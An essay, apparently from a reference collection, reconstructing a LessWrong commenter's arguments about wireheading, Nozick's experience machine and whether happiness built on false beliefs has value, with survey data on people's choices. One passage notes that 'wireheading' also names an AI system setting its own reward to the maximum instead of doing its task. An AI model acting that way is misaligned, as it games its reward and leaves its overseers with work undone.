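# TheOtherDave's LessWrong comments on wireheading, pleasure and preference satisfaction

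## Who TheOtherDave was and what the wireheading debate was about

TheOtherDave was the username of a frequent commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site about human rationality and artificial intelligence. He was active there from about 2010 to 2017 and wrote about many subjects, including wireheading, which means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain's reward system directly, whatever is happening in the person's life. LessWrong readers argued about wireheading for years because it tests hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. Hedonism seems to imply that a safe, permanent wire in the head would be about the best thing that could happen to anyone. If hedonism is false, whoever designs a powerful AI to serve people would need to know what matters besides pleasure. LessWrong users called a very powerful AI whose goals are good for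 humanity a Friendly AI.

### His record and his way of arguing

TheOtherDave wrote roughly 6,900 comments on LessWrong and only two posts. One post, from about 2010, was a link about ways to make money from cures for akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment). The other, from about a year later, was titled "'Rational' vs 'Optimized'". He never wrote an essay on pleasure or value, so his views on them appear only in replies. This affects how to read them, because he was nearly always answering a hypothetical that someone else had made up, on that person's terms, and nobody made him explain how his answers fit together.

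TheOtherDave had a habit of restating the other person's position, often more bluntly than they had, and then asking whether he had it right. In a discussion of why LessWrong discouraged political argument, another user kept comparing politics with religion. TheOtherDave first pointed out that the site had no agreed view on the best brand of car either, yet nobody banned talk about cars, since those conversations stayed civil. A few replies later, he said he thought the other user disliked the site's endorsement of atheism, feared downvotes for saying so, and was drawing a parallel with politics to make the endorsement look inconsistent. "Have I correctly understood your subtext?" he asked. Quite a few sentences in his comments state someone else's view in this way to check that he has understood it, so a reader who quotes one has to check whose opinion it is.

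Some of his comments bear more directly on value. He agreed that his own preferences were not coherent, stable or self-consistent. He had once argued that a system storing many people's minds could save space by replacing everyone's private memories of a television series with pointers to one shared copy. Three years later, he returned to that conversation and said he cared "less and less" about preserving a self made of such details. He mentioned that he had disliked peppers before he had a stroke and liked them afterwards, which startled him but did not make him feel like someone else. He was fairly calm about this small change in his tastes, but the comment does not show that he would be as calm about an operation that changed what he cared about most.

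### Which comments are his

The fullest discussion of pleasure involving TheOtherDave took place in the replies to *Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?*, a 2011 post by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern about a village of Satmar Hasidic Jews in New York State. About 70 percent of the village's 21,000 residents lived in households below the federal poverty line, and Gwern asked whether they were unhappy. A user called Ghatanathoah eventually replied that it made no difference, because the villagers' happiness came from mistaken beliefs. Somebody compared such happiness to wireheading, and a user called Bugmaster then asked why a rational person would turn down a year of it.

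The commenters' names are missing from the surviving text of this discussion, but two remarks show that TheOtherDave took part. In the section on wireheading, one person answers a question with "See my response to TheOtherDave, above." Further down, another person tells a sceptic, who had kept asking what it means to call happiness valuable, that they have read the sceptic's "entire discussion" with TheOtherDave, who had already said pretty much everything they would have said. Ghatanathoah almost certainly wrote the second remark, since its writer goes on to defend the claim about mistaken beliefs as their own.

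This makes it very likely that he wrote the main replies to the sceptic, but it does not establish who wrote any single comment. The comment most relevant to wireheading, which contains the words "I value pleasure", can be attributed to him only by inference. It continues an exchange with Bugmaster and uses the same terms as an earlier reply there to weigh a person's pleasure against projects they might value more. In another comment in the thread, about trust in a marriage, the writer uses their own husband as the example and asks "Yes?" after each step. TheOtherDave mentions a husband in a comment that does carry his name, and checking at every step is characteristic of him, though neither detail would be strong evidence alone.

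### Wireheading and the experience machine

The idea of wireheading goes back to a 1954 experiment at McGill University in Montreal, in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them switch on the current by pressing a lever. With the electrode in certain places, such as the septal area, a rat would press the lever hundreds of times an hour for no other reward. Popular accounts often add that the rats kept pressing until they starved. *Wireheading*, an essay on whether such implants could become a consumer product, traces the word to Larry Niven's Known Space science fiction stories. It also reports that Robert Heath, at Tulane University, put electrodes into the brains of 26 severely mentally ill patients between 1950 and 1952 and believed he had located the brain's pleasure and pain systems.

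AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, describes wireheading as turning up an imaginary counter in someone's head that determines how satisfied they are with their situation, while the situation stays the same. People now also use the word for an AI system that sets its own reward to the maximum instead of doing its task, which overlaps with what researchers call reward tampering.

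Robert Nozick described a different device, the experience machine, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists float a person in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and provide any experiences that person wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly to choose the next two years. While in the tank, they believe that everything is really happening. Nozick also stipulated that everyone else could plug in, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others.

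Nozick thought we should refuse, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, and want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. People also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave, kind or clever. Finally, the machine limits its user to a world made by humans, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagined two more machines to fix these faults. A "transformation machine" would make people into whatever sort of person they wished to be, and a "result machine" would produce whatever results they wanted in the real world. He still thought something was missing, and concluded that we are disturbed by the machines living our lives for us.

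A wirehead has only pleasure, but they need not have any false beliefs and can know that they are lying in a room with a wire in their head. The person in Nozick's tank experiences friendship, work and setbacks, perhaps with no more pleasure than an ordinary good life contains, but nearly all their beliefs about their own life are false. Someone who refuses the wire because they want more than pleasure might still be tempted by the tank, while someone with no objection to bliss might refuse the tank because the novel they would believe they were writing would not exist.

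LessWrong writers often conflated wireheading with Nozick's experience machine. Luke Muehlhauser, who later in 2011 became executive director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on Friendly AI, proposed what he called a variation on Nozick. Scientists would wire your brain to a machine that kept you in "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" throughout a life much longer than normal. They would then shoot you and the machine into deep space at close to the speed of light, so nobody could ever interfere. Unlike Nozick's machine, which could simulate writing a novel or making friends, this one would provide only pleasure, and you would be alone. One commenter replied that he would turn down a device that produced bare pleasure, because he doubted it would work as promised, but would accept a simulation as good as the one in *The Matrix* with himself in charge. Refusing Muehlhauser's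 offer is therefore weak evidence about how someone would respond to Nozick's. They might refuse because they dislike solitude or don't believe anything so monotonous would stay pleasant.

### Wanting and liking

Muehlhauser made the offer at the start of "Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone", a June 2011 post. He was arguing against people who claimed that all human action aims at pleasure, or that programming a superintelligent machine to maximize pleasure would solve the problem of Friendly AI. Most people he asked turned the pleasure machine down. Later surveys on Nozick's version suggest that people refuse partly because they are attached to their present lives. Muehlhauser granted that people can be mistaken about their own desires, so he followed the thought experiment with neuroscience.

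The research he drew on, much of it by Kent Berridge and his colleagues, separates wanting, the drive to get something, from liking, the enjoyment of it once one has it. People take them for one thing because they usually occur together and their brain circuits overlap. To tell them apart, researchers need a sign of enjoyment that does not depend on how hard an animal works, and they found one in facial expressions. Rats and human infants both lick their lips at sugar water and gape at bitter water. Hungry rats lick their lips more at sweet tastes than full ones do, just as hungry people say that food tastes better. Animals show wanting through effort, and wanting depends heavily on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain.

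Reducing dopamine leaves enjoyment intact. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost a large share of their dopamine neurons, find chocolate milk as pleasant as other people do. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people want amphetamine and cocaine, but not how much they enjoy taking them. Conversely, mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food and resist distraction better, but show no more sign of enjoying the food.

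Muehlhauser also cited an experiment against a reply a hedonist could make, that all this wanting is just a lingering memory of past enjoyment. Researchers gave very salty water to rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats had never found such strong salt pleasant, because it is unpleasant to a rat that has enough, but their brains still showed the signals of wanting.

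The results make the old lever-pressing experiments harder to interpret. A rat that presses hundreds of times an hour certainly wants the current, but it may not enjoy it. A real implant might likewise produce endless craving with little pleasure. The LessWrong debate mostly set this problem aside by stipulating that wireheading gives a lot of real pleasure.

Muehlhauser's post is weak as an argument about AI because it shows that people are driven towards things for reasons other than the pleasure of having them, but not that those things are worth having. The commenter Hul-Gil made roughly this point under the post: if a drug leaves someone craving what no longer pleases them, perhaps it has simply fooled the brain. Another commenter used the example of a smoker who hates smoking but still does it. Nobody would want an AI to satisfy that craving by supplying cigarettes. Others pointed out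 that a more thorough machine could stimulate the wanting circuits along with the liking ones, leaving the user with no unmet wants. Even if people want more than pleasure, concluding that an AI should give them more than pleasure requires a further premise about which wants count, and brain research does not supply one.

### muflax's challenge

A LessWrong user called muflax asked for that missing premise in a post titled "Why No Wireheading?". muflax took the strictest case, a device that finds all the brain's reward circuitry and stimulates it directly, in effect a vastly improved heroin. "Reward" here covered any enjoyable feeling, so wanting excitement or contentment as well as bliss was no reason to refuse the device. muflax then asked for a good reason to keep either complicated values, which would require at least a private simulated world, or values about the world outside the head,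 which no simulation could satisfy. In the terms used above, muflax wanted a reason to prefer the tank to the wire, or real life to both.

muflax had collected every argument on offer and found them all weak, mostly because they assumed what they set out to prove. People said that they "valued" truth or achievement or other people's welfare. To muflax this sounded like someone reporting the presence of the Holy Ghost: they sense something odd inside and attach a very specific claim to it. How does anyone know that a thing is a value of theirs? What process creates values, and how would a person find out that they had got one wrong? muflax had a simpler account of human behaviour, on which people predict which actions will bring a rewarding feeling, try them, and drop the ones that fail. If muflax wanted something and getting it brought no such feeling, muflax would conclude that the prediction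 had been bad. This takes the very cases that impressed Muehlhauser, wanting without liking, and files them under error.

The best reply in the comments used the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The AI uses its model of the world to predict how many paperclips each available action would lead to, then takes the action with the highest number. One available action might be to rewrite the model so that it predicts an enormous number of paperclips. But the AI evaluates that action with its current model, which predicts that the edit would make no paperclips, so it chooses something else. Even though the AI has no feelings to be rewarded with, its choices depend on the actual number of paperclips rather than its own estimate of that number.

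That answers the suspicion that caring about the world directly makes no sense, but it leaves open whether humans are built that way. muflax could still say that people, unlike the paperclip machine, learn what to pursue from how it feels. Another commenter asked why reward should be the default when other goals prove hard to define, given that people have used all sorts of things as the default. The commenter admitted to having no argument that would persuade muflax, and thought muflax had none for the other side either.

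## When he would accept wireheading

TheOtherDave would accept wireheading on certain conditions, which emerged in his exchange with Bugmaster. The exchange probably took place in 2013, about two years after Gwern posted *Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?* LessWrong numbered comments in sequence, and a comment in this exchange was numbered shortly before TheOtherDave's comment about storing memories of a television series. He returned to the television conversation in about 2016, "after three years".

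### Bugmaster's offer

Bugmaster described two ways of spending the next year. The first was an all-expenses-paid vacation in which people could do anything they liked except wirehead. The second was wireheading, at close to the greatest pleasure possible and with few if any side effects afterwards. Bugmaster asked why a rational person would ever choose the vacation. When another commenter was unenthusiastic about vacations, Bugmaster explained that the word only meant a year free of obligations other than those people set themselves, so someone could carry on with their present job if they wanted to. The first option was therefore whatever the person most wanted to do other than wirehead, which makes it more attractive than an ordinary vacation.

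TheOtherDave was unsure what this had to do with him, since he had only been arguing that it is perfectly clear what people mean when they call a year of happy, healthy life valuable. But he gave two reasons, among other possible ones, why someone might turn down the wire. They might expect to spend the year earning money, or learning skills for a better-paid job, and so be able to afford two years of wireheading later. Or they might be committed to a project, such as buying malaria nets, doing research towards a Friendly AI or bringing up their children. They would choose the project if they would get more done without the wire and valued the project sufficiently more than their own pleasure.

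We know this answer was TheOtherDave's from a later comment by Bugmaster. When someone asked for Bugmaster's own attitude to the year of wireheading, Bugmaster replied, "See my response to TheOtherDave, above." Only one earlier comment by Bugmaster describes such an attitude, and it is the response to these two reasons.

In that response Bugmaster accepted both reasons, then tried to remove them by changing the offer to wireheading that lasted two years, ten years or the rest of the person's life. Planning to earn money now and wirehead later is no reason to refuse a lifetime offer, because there would be no time left to spend the money. It was a weak reason to refuse wireheading anyway, since the person was only saving up for more of it.

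The project is still a reason to refuse a longer offer, as Bugmaster agreed. A longer offer brings more pleasure, but it also takes away more years of work on the project. It may make the case for refusing stronger, because a lifetime of wireheading would end most projects that a year would only delay. But some projects finish. A parent who refused at 35 for the sake of the children might no longer have that reason at 65, when the children have left home.

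Bugmaster's last change was to imagine a post-scarcity world where everybody could choose between the two options, and to ask whether any rational reason to refuse would remain. *David Udell's Shortform*, a series of brief LessWrong notes, describes a similar question that people ask those who chase money as if it were an end in itself: what would you do if money were no issue and you had lots of time? They get a blank stare. Bugmaster was asking about every kind of useful work. Most LessWrong users, Bugmaster included, felt a strong aversion to wireheading, and Bugmaster wanted to know whether the aversion was rational or a bias.

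TheOtherDave very probably wrote the reply that begins "(shrug) Sure", since it directly answers Bugmaster's questions to him. The writer argued that he ought to wirehead if he valued pleasure at all and could do nothing to advance anything he valued more, because wireheading would then have the highest expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). He put it more briefly as "if nothing else I do can matter, I might as well wirehead."

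### The rule and a worked example

TheOtherDave stated his general rule in the comment containing the words "I value pleasure", which is also attributed to him only by inference. Another commenter had suspected Bugmaster of assuming that pleasure is by definition what people want, and that people must therefore want a machine for maximal pleasure most of all. Without relying on that definition, TheOtherDave said that he endorsed wireheading if it gave him more pleasure than not wireheading and did not require him to give up anything he valued more than pleasure. He called these big "ifs" and could not readily imagine a world in which they were true.

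The rule can be written as an inequality. He should wirehead if

P(wire) − P(no wire) > C

where P(wire) and P(no wire) are the values he places on the pleasure he would have with and without the wire, and C is the value he places on everything else he would lose by wireheading.

This is a slightly generous version of what he wrote. Taken literally, his words would rule out wireheading if it meant losing any amount of something he valued more than pleasure, so a single malaria net could outweigh a lifetime of bliss. They would also give no weight to losing things he valued less than pleasure, however large the loss. He probably didn't mean that, because in his first answer the person had to value the project "sufficiently more" than their pleasure, and in the post-scarcity answer he chose the act with the highest expected value. Both imply that he was weighing amounts.

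He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose a woman values the pleasure of a wireheaded year at 100 and the pleasure of a free year at 30. In the free year she would also raise money for malaria nets, and she values doing so at 120.

| Situation | Extra pleasure from the wire | Other value lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her fundraising pays for malaria nets | 100 − 30 = 70 | 120 | She refuses |
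| Malaria is gone, and nothing else she does can matter | 100 − 30 = 70 | 0 | She wireheads |
| Malaria is gone, and a free year is just as pleasurable | 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 | Neither choice is better |
| Malaria remains, but a surgeon offers to stop her caring about it and then wirehead her | 100 − 30 = 70 | 120, by her values before surgery | She refuses |

The tie in the third row comes from an addition he made to the post-scarcity case. He wrote that if he would get the same benefits whether or not he wireheaded, it would no longer be true that he ought to wirehead, nor would it be true that he ought not to. In that world, there would be no act that he ought or ought not to do. He thought this sounded "kind of cool", though he recognized the social pressure to say otherwise.

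His conclusion is too broad for the case he described. If the wire and a free year are tied, the woman has no reason to prefer one to the other, but she could still spend the free year hitting her thumb with a hammer, which would be worse than either. There would be no "ought" of any kind only if she got the same benefits whatever she did, which he may have been assuming. He was also using "ought" to mean only that an act has the highest expected value. Someone who thinks people should keep their promises even when nobody benefits would still find things they ought to do in his world.

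### Why he rejected value editing

TheOtherDave saw that somebody could easily meet his conditions by editing him so that he no longer valued anything more than pleasure, but he rejected this "outright".

After the surgery, the woman in the example would value the wire at 70 and malaria nets at 0, so she would be delighted with the wire. But she has to decide before the surgery, when she still cares about malaria, and the people who would have slept under her nets will catch it whether or not she goes on caring. The paperclip machine in the replies to muflax refused to tamper with its own predictions for much the same reason, since it judged the change by the goal it already had.

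His refusal would follow from the inequality even if he had no special attachment to his present values. If the extra pleasure already outweighs everything else the woman would lose, she can wirehead as she is, so the surgery is unnecessary. If it does not, she should refuse by her own present reckoning, and the surgery is harmful because it changes her decision only by making her ignore something she now thinks important. This also explains how he could accept wireheading in a world without scarcity, where nobody has malaria and the woman has nothing left to do about it, but reject the surgery while people are still dying of it.

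A defender of editing might answer that she would be grateful afterwards, so perhaps she is mistaken now about what she wants. One LessWrong user had compared refusing the wire with refusing to try sushi. Someone who refuses sushi because they expect to hate it, and then loves it, made a wrong prediction. People who refuse the wire usually expect, correctly, to enjoy it enormously, so they aren't making that mistake. Another user imagined an "anti-wirehead", whose brain has been rewired to feel excruciating pain and yet do everything it can to keep the pain going. The anti-wirehead would also endorse their condition afterwards. If a good enough surgeon can make anybody approve of anything, approval after surgery is no evidence that the surgery was a good idea.

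One commenter in the same debate argued the opposite, that a person's possible future self matters as much as their present one, so people should change their preferences to make them easier to satisfy. But if ease of satisfaction is what counts, pleasure is a strange thing to make people want, because it would be easier to edit everyone to want only that the sun rise tomorrow.

Another commenter pointed out a problem with judging everything by present values. People expect some of their values to change over the decades, and many don't mind. Someone who opposes polygamy today might be horrified to learn that they will approve of it in fifty years, or might not care. TheOtherDave himself didn't mind if some of his tastes changed. His reason for refusing the edit applies to changes that would make him give up something he now cares about a great deal, and much less to other changes.

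### People who do not want the wire at all

Other commenters thought Bugmaster's question had a simpler answer. One said that a rational person might not regard pleasure as a goal, and that they would refuse the year of wireheading outright. Another replied to the lifetime offer by saying that if someone doesn't want wireheading, offering more of it makes the offer worse.

Neither reply refutes his rule. He offered it "for my own part", and in the post-scarcity case he made valuing pleasure at all a condition. Someone who places no value on pleasure gets nothing from wireheading, so the left side of the inequality is zero and they never have a reason to accept. He would also agree that a longer offer can be worse. If the woman loses 120 and gains 70 each year, she is 50 worse off after one year of wireheading and 500 worse off after ten.

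TheOtherDave and a person who dislikes the condition of being a wirehead would make different choices only when they had no project left to lose. TheOtherDave would then accept wireheading, because his objection was that it would keep him from his work. The other person would still refuse, since they would dislike being a wirehead as much in a rich world as in a poor one. TheOtherDave's rule can count this dislike as part of C, but he shows no sign of feeling it.

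One objection raised under muflax's post *Why No Wireheading* is that pleasure is not the obvious default when other goals fail. This also applies to him less than it might seem to. He already valued pleasure and supposed that everything he valued more was out of reach, so he was not looking for a default.

### Valuing the doing itself

A harder case is someone who values doing things themselves even when it adds nothing to the world. A man might want to build a boat, though machines make better ones for free and nobody needs his. Nozick thought that people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and this man would feel he had missed something if he spent the year wireheading instead.

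TheOtherDave described the post-scarcity world as one where he couldn't add value "along any other axis". If an axis is anything that a person cares about, the man's wish to build the boat himself counts, since plentiful boats don't satisfy it. The rule then allows him to refuse the wire. But in that case the end of scarcity isn't enough to make wireheading the best choice, because most people want to do some things themselves. If TheOtherDave meant adding something that the world lacks, building the boat doesn't count, and under the rule the man should take the wire.

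His wording supports both readings. "Anything which I value more than pleasure" is broad enough to include building a boat. But he described the benefits he might get in a post-scarcity world as "happiness, pleasure, etc.", which are things a person receives. His examples of projects were also mostly about results. A donor who wants fewer people to die of malaria should be glad if somebody else achieves that first. Bringing up children is different, because many parents would not let a machine do it for them even if it did it better.

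The original rule handles the boat builder more easily than the remark about axes does. The rule depends on what a person would lose by wireheading, and he would lose the building of his boat, whether or not that adds value to anything. The rule also covers contact with reality. A wirehead need not be deceived about anything, but they do lose their dealings with real people and things, even if it would be odd to call those dealings a project that someone advances.

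TheOtherDave would probably have accepted this. In the later comment about memories, he told another user that it was fine if they wanted to keep something he himself would happily lose, because "you care about what you care about". I suspect he wasn't thinking of such values when he answered Bugmaster.

Even so, the boat builder should refuse the wire only if he values doing things himself more than the extra pleasure, which Bugmaster had set close to the maximum. With the invented figures, he should refuse if building the boat is worth 80 to him and accept if it is worth 20. TheOtherDave gave no method for finding out which value is correct. A man who feels strongly that he would hate to give up his boat might value building it at 80, or he might value it at 20 and have the same unexplained aversion that had made Bugmaster ask the question.

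## Whether happiness based on a false belief has value

TheOtherDave's exchange about wireheading grew out of an argument about religion. In the replies to *Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?*, Ghatanathoah compared the villagers to a donor who is happy because they think they are helping starving refugees, when in fact a con man invented the refugees and keeps the money. The donor values this happiness but, in Ghatanathoah's view, is mistaken to do so. When a sceptic asked what it meant to say this happiness "isn't valuable", Ghatanathoah answered that people in general don't value it, and that they want to know, for example, whether their spouse is cheating even if the answer will make them miserable.

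Ghatanathoah allowed exceptions where a false belief was only the lesser evil. Ghatanathoah would press a button that implanted a comforting false belief when faced with decades of torture, and would rather tell someone a comforting lie than a distressing one.

The sceptic was still confused, and TheOtherDave tried to explain what the claim could mean. Here too, he probably wrote each reply attributed to him, but this is an inference.

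### Alice and the poison

The sceptic gave the example of Alice, whose belief in Jesus brings her a lot of happiness in an otherwise dreary life, and asked what it means to say that her happiness isn't valuable if Christianity is false.

TheOtherDave suggested that Ghatanathoah's claim might mean that Alice would stop valuing the happiness her belief had given her if she came to think the belief was mistaken. She also would not choose to go back to her old confidence to recover that happiness. But he expected this to be "simply false" for most people in Alice's position.

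The sceptic objected that people sometimes give up true beliefs, so a change of mind doesn't show that the old belief was mistaken. The sceptic also pointed out that Ghatanathoah had said the happiness "is not" valuable, rather than that Alice might stop valuing it one day. TheOtherDave accepted the first point and answered the second with an imaginary dialogue. A says that drinking poison isn't valuable. B replies that Alice will value drinking poison if she believes it is medicine. A says she wouldn't if she knew what it was, and B complains that A never mentioned knowing. TheOtherDave thought B's position was "just goofy", because people don't value drinking poison even though they can be wrong about what they are drinking.

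He added that LessWrong users sometimes called this the distinction between desire and volition. Alice desires to drink what is in the glass, which is poison, but her volition is to drink medicine, because that is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. He wasn't keen on the terms but thought the distinction was important.

The sceptic did not accept the analogy, arguing that drinking poison is an action with clear consequences, while happiness is an emotional state. They asked whether a new father's happiness is worthless if he is overjoyed because he thinks his daughter is the best child in the world, which is almost certainly false. They asked the same about a medieval peasant who finds life worth living only because of what he hears in the cathedral on Sundays. The sceptic disliked how ready people were to judge the value of other people's feelings. TheOtherDave said he now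 understood the sceptic's position and thanked them for clarifying.

Ghatanathoah later replied that the father is expressing love for his daughter and doesn't literally believe that she outranks all other babies. For the peasant, worship might be the lesser of two evils if it kept his life from being utterly miserable.

The sceptic was right that the analogy is weak. Poison harms whoever drinks it, whatever they believe, whereas Alice the Christian really does get her comfort, though not the love of Jesus, which she also wanted. If the poison tasted of strawberries, the drinker would really enjoy the taste, but that would be a poor reason to drink it. The dispute is about whether Alice's comfort is worth having without the love, and the poison case doesn't help with that because nothing in it resembles the comfort, except perhaps the taste.

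The two cases also differ in what each person would want if they knew the facts. Someone who learned that the glass contained poison would put it down, but TheOtherDave expected that most people like Alice would want their faith back after learning it was false. By that standard, her comfort is valuable to her even though it is based on a false belief. He didn't draw this conclusion himself, but it suggests that he was explaining Ghatanathoah's claim without fully agreeing with it.

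### Valuable to whom?

The sceptic still said they didn't know what "is not valuable" meant. They thought value was basically a measure of desire, so telling someone that their happiness isn't valuable amounts to telling them they don't really want it. The sceptic asked how anyone else could know that.

TheOtherDave agreed that nothing is valuable without someone to value it. He called "is valuable" a two-place predicate, so a statement using it is incomplete until we know what is valuable and to whom. "Is poisonous" works the same way. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, but people have no trouble with the word because they take it to mean poisonous to typical humans. He thought they understood "valuable" the same way, and he was confident that a typical human values an extra year of happy, healthy life. If he was wrong about that, his statement was false but not vague. The sceptic had also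 asked him to estimate the value of masturbation, as "a close cousin of wireheading". He guessed, less confidently, that a typical human values that too.

On this reading, Ghatanathoah was making a testable claim about what most people want, but such a claim can be false of a particular person. Peanuts aren't poisonous in the ordinary sense, yet they can kill someone with an allergy. Even if a typical human doesn't value happiness that comes from a false belief, Alice might value hers a great deal. TheOtherDave had shown that the word "valuable" was clear enough to use, but he had not answered the sceptic's complaint about judging other people's feelings.

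### An honest marriage and a dishonest one

Ghatanathoah later repeated that people generally don't value happiness that comes from falsehoods, and added that almost everyone hates being lied to. The sceptic changed the claim slightly, saying that people don't value happiness that they *believe* comes from falsehoods. TheOtherDave then explained in detail how much difference this makes.

He imagined two cases. In H1, he is happy because he believes that he and his husband have a loving, honest marriage, and they do. In H2, he is happy because he believes the same thing, but his husband is deceiving him. In both cases he believes that his happiness comes from a truth, so he can't tell from the inside whether it does.

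Someone might hold the strict view that happiness has value only if it doesn't come from a falsehood, even one they don't know about. If they discovered after ten years that their husband had been lying all along, they might feel cheated, regret those years, and wish they had known sooner so they could have made informed choices.

Someone else might hold the lenient view that happiness loses its value only if they believe it comes from a falsehood. They would value both H1 and H2. If they discovered the lies after ten years, they might be relieved that they hadn't found out sooner, because knowing would have ruined ten years of happiness.

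TheOtherDave concluded that someone who holds the strict view should prefer to know the truth, while someone who holds the lenient view should prefer to remain deceived.

To use invented numbers, suppose that a man's belief in his marriage gives him happiness worth 10 a year. Finding out about the lies would reduce his happiness by 20, but he would then build a new, honest life worth 6 a year. Over the next ten years, finding out is worth (10 × 6) − 20 = 40 on either view. Staying deceived is worth 100 on the lenient view, so he should hope that nobody tells him, but it is worth 0 on the strict view, so he should ask whether he is being lied to.

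But the strict view recommends asking only because he has time to use the answer. If he were going to die next week, learning the truth would make him miserable and he would gain nothing from it. Happiness that is worth nothing is still no worse than misery, so he could hold the strict view and reasonably prefer not to know, unless he also valued knowing the truth for its own sake. TheOtherDave's example allows for this, because the deceived person's regret is partly about having been unable to make informed choices.

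He finished by asking whether the sceptic thought the lenient view, but not the strict one, was generally true of people. The surviving text contains no answer. He also didn't say which view he held. He introduced each one with "suppose hypothetically" and was trying to get the sceptic to choose between them. His rule for accepting wireheading doesn't show which view he held either, since a wirehead need not believe anything false.

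The refugee example shows that Ghatanathoah held the strict view. People's desire to know whether their spouse is cheating gives that view some support, because someone who held the lenient view and felt secure in their marriage would have no reason to ask. But people also have practical reasons to ask, such as wanting to leave or to protect their savings, whatever they think about the happiness they have had so far.

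### Inside the experience machine

A person in Nozick's experience machine is in something like H2 for most of their life. They are overjoyed because they believe they have written a great novel, but they haven't. On the strict view, that joy is worthless, which gives them a reason to leave unless life outside would be miserable. On the lenient view, they have no reason to leave as long as they don't know where they are. If someone told them, their happiness would lose its value, but erasing their memory of the conversation would restore that value.

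More strangely, the lenient view implies that the falsehood of happiness in the machine is no reason for people who haven't yet plugged in to stay out. The view judges happiness by what someone believes while enjoying it, so in TheOtherDave's example, the ten years with a lying husband still count as valuable after the lies come out. People who haven't yet plugged in know that the novel will be imaginary, but they will believe in it once they are in the tank, so their happiness there will be valuable too. If people refuse to plug in because the happiness would be false, most of them can't hold the lenient view, and the sceptic was wrong about what people value.

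A machine that people could enter together would complicate this. Ghatanathoah argued in another discussion that many more people would plug in if their friends and relatives could join them. A couple who plugged in together could have an honest marriage inside the machine, and their happiness about it would be H1 even if their house was simulated. The LessWrong essay *contact with reality* makes the related point that being plugged into a machine does not determine how much contact with reality a person has.

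### What people choose in surveys

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested whether people refuse the experience machine because they care about reality. In his 2010 study, participants imagined a reliable source telling them that they had been living in such a machine and offering to unplug them. If people value reality for itself, most should want to leave. The participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, with 24 for each version of the story. When life outside meant a maximum-security prison, 87 percent preferred to stay in the machine. When it meant being a millionaire in Monaco, 50 percent did, as Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*.

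De Brigard attributed these results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On his account, people dislike giving up the life they are used to, whether it is real or virtual.

The prison result is weak evidence, since even someone who thought happiness in the machine was worthless might prefer it to misery. The Monaco scenario is a better test, but with only 24 people the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that people might stay to keep their existing relationships, which is a sensible reason and not a bias. De Brigard's story also doesn't remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo.

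Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove it. He gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven stories. Of the 79 students given Nozick's original version, 66 (84 percent) chose reality. Another version asked students what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. He would not remember making the choice and would think he was in reality either way. Of the students given this version, 54.5 percent chose the machine. Rowland says that 82 students answered this question, but Weijers's notes give 77, which fits the percentage better (42 out of 77).

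Weijers attributed about 12 percentage points of the change to removing the status quo, another 12 to having students choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and about 16 to removing other distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine would work. In an earlier comparison, from 2011, 60 percent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had no status quo, against 48 percent of 93 students when he was starting from reality. These effects are modest beside the 84 percent who turned down Nozick's machine. Weijers had argued in an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explained people's refusals, but his later figures suggest that it explains a minority of them.

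Rowland noticed another problem with the Boris story. The machine offered Boris a much more enjoyable life, so people who chose it might still value reality, but less than the extra pleasure. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either place and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which is what a consistent hedonist should say, but only one of the 73 wrote that they would have ticked it.

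Rowland's result is evidence that the lenient view doesn't describe most people, since they preferred the real life even though Boris would believe in his life equally in both places. The strict view doesn't fit well either, because if happiness in the machine were worth nothing, it is hard to see why more than half of Weijers's students would recommend the machine just because it offered more happiness. Many people seem to think that happiness based on a falsehood is worth something, but less than the same happiness based on a truth.

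TheOtherDave did not offer the sceptic this option. Under it, whether someone should want to know the truth depends on how much less they value happiness based on a false belief. In the marriage example, finding out was worth 40. If the deceived husband's happiness is worth 5 a year instead of 10, staying deceived is worth 50 and he shouldn't ask. If it is worth 3 a year, staying deceived is worth 30 and he should.

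Researchers have also looked at other reasons for refusing the machine. In a later survey, *Experience machine experiments*, Weijers followed up Smith's suggestion about existing relationships and concluded that they matter a lot. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with less disruptive options, including a pill that produces the experiences. Someone who would take the pill but refuse the machine may mainly object to the tank and electrodes. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as a possible explanation and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

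These surveys measure what people say they would choose, which is different from what is good for them. A hedonist could reply to Rowland that people have learned to prefer reality because real friends and achievements usually make them happier, and that they keep this preference in an imaginary case where it no longer benefits them. If "valuable" means valuable to a typical human, as TheOtherDave thought, surveys are more relevant, but people may not know what they would choose. Smith argued that nobody filling in a questionnaire can share the state of mind of someone really facing such a decision, though Weijers disagrees.

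The surveys also ask about replacing a person's whole life, whereas Alice and the deceived husband each have one important false belief in a life that is otherwise real. Someone might refuse the machine because they would lose their family and work, and still be glad nobody had told them about an affair.

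## What an AI serving human values should optimize

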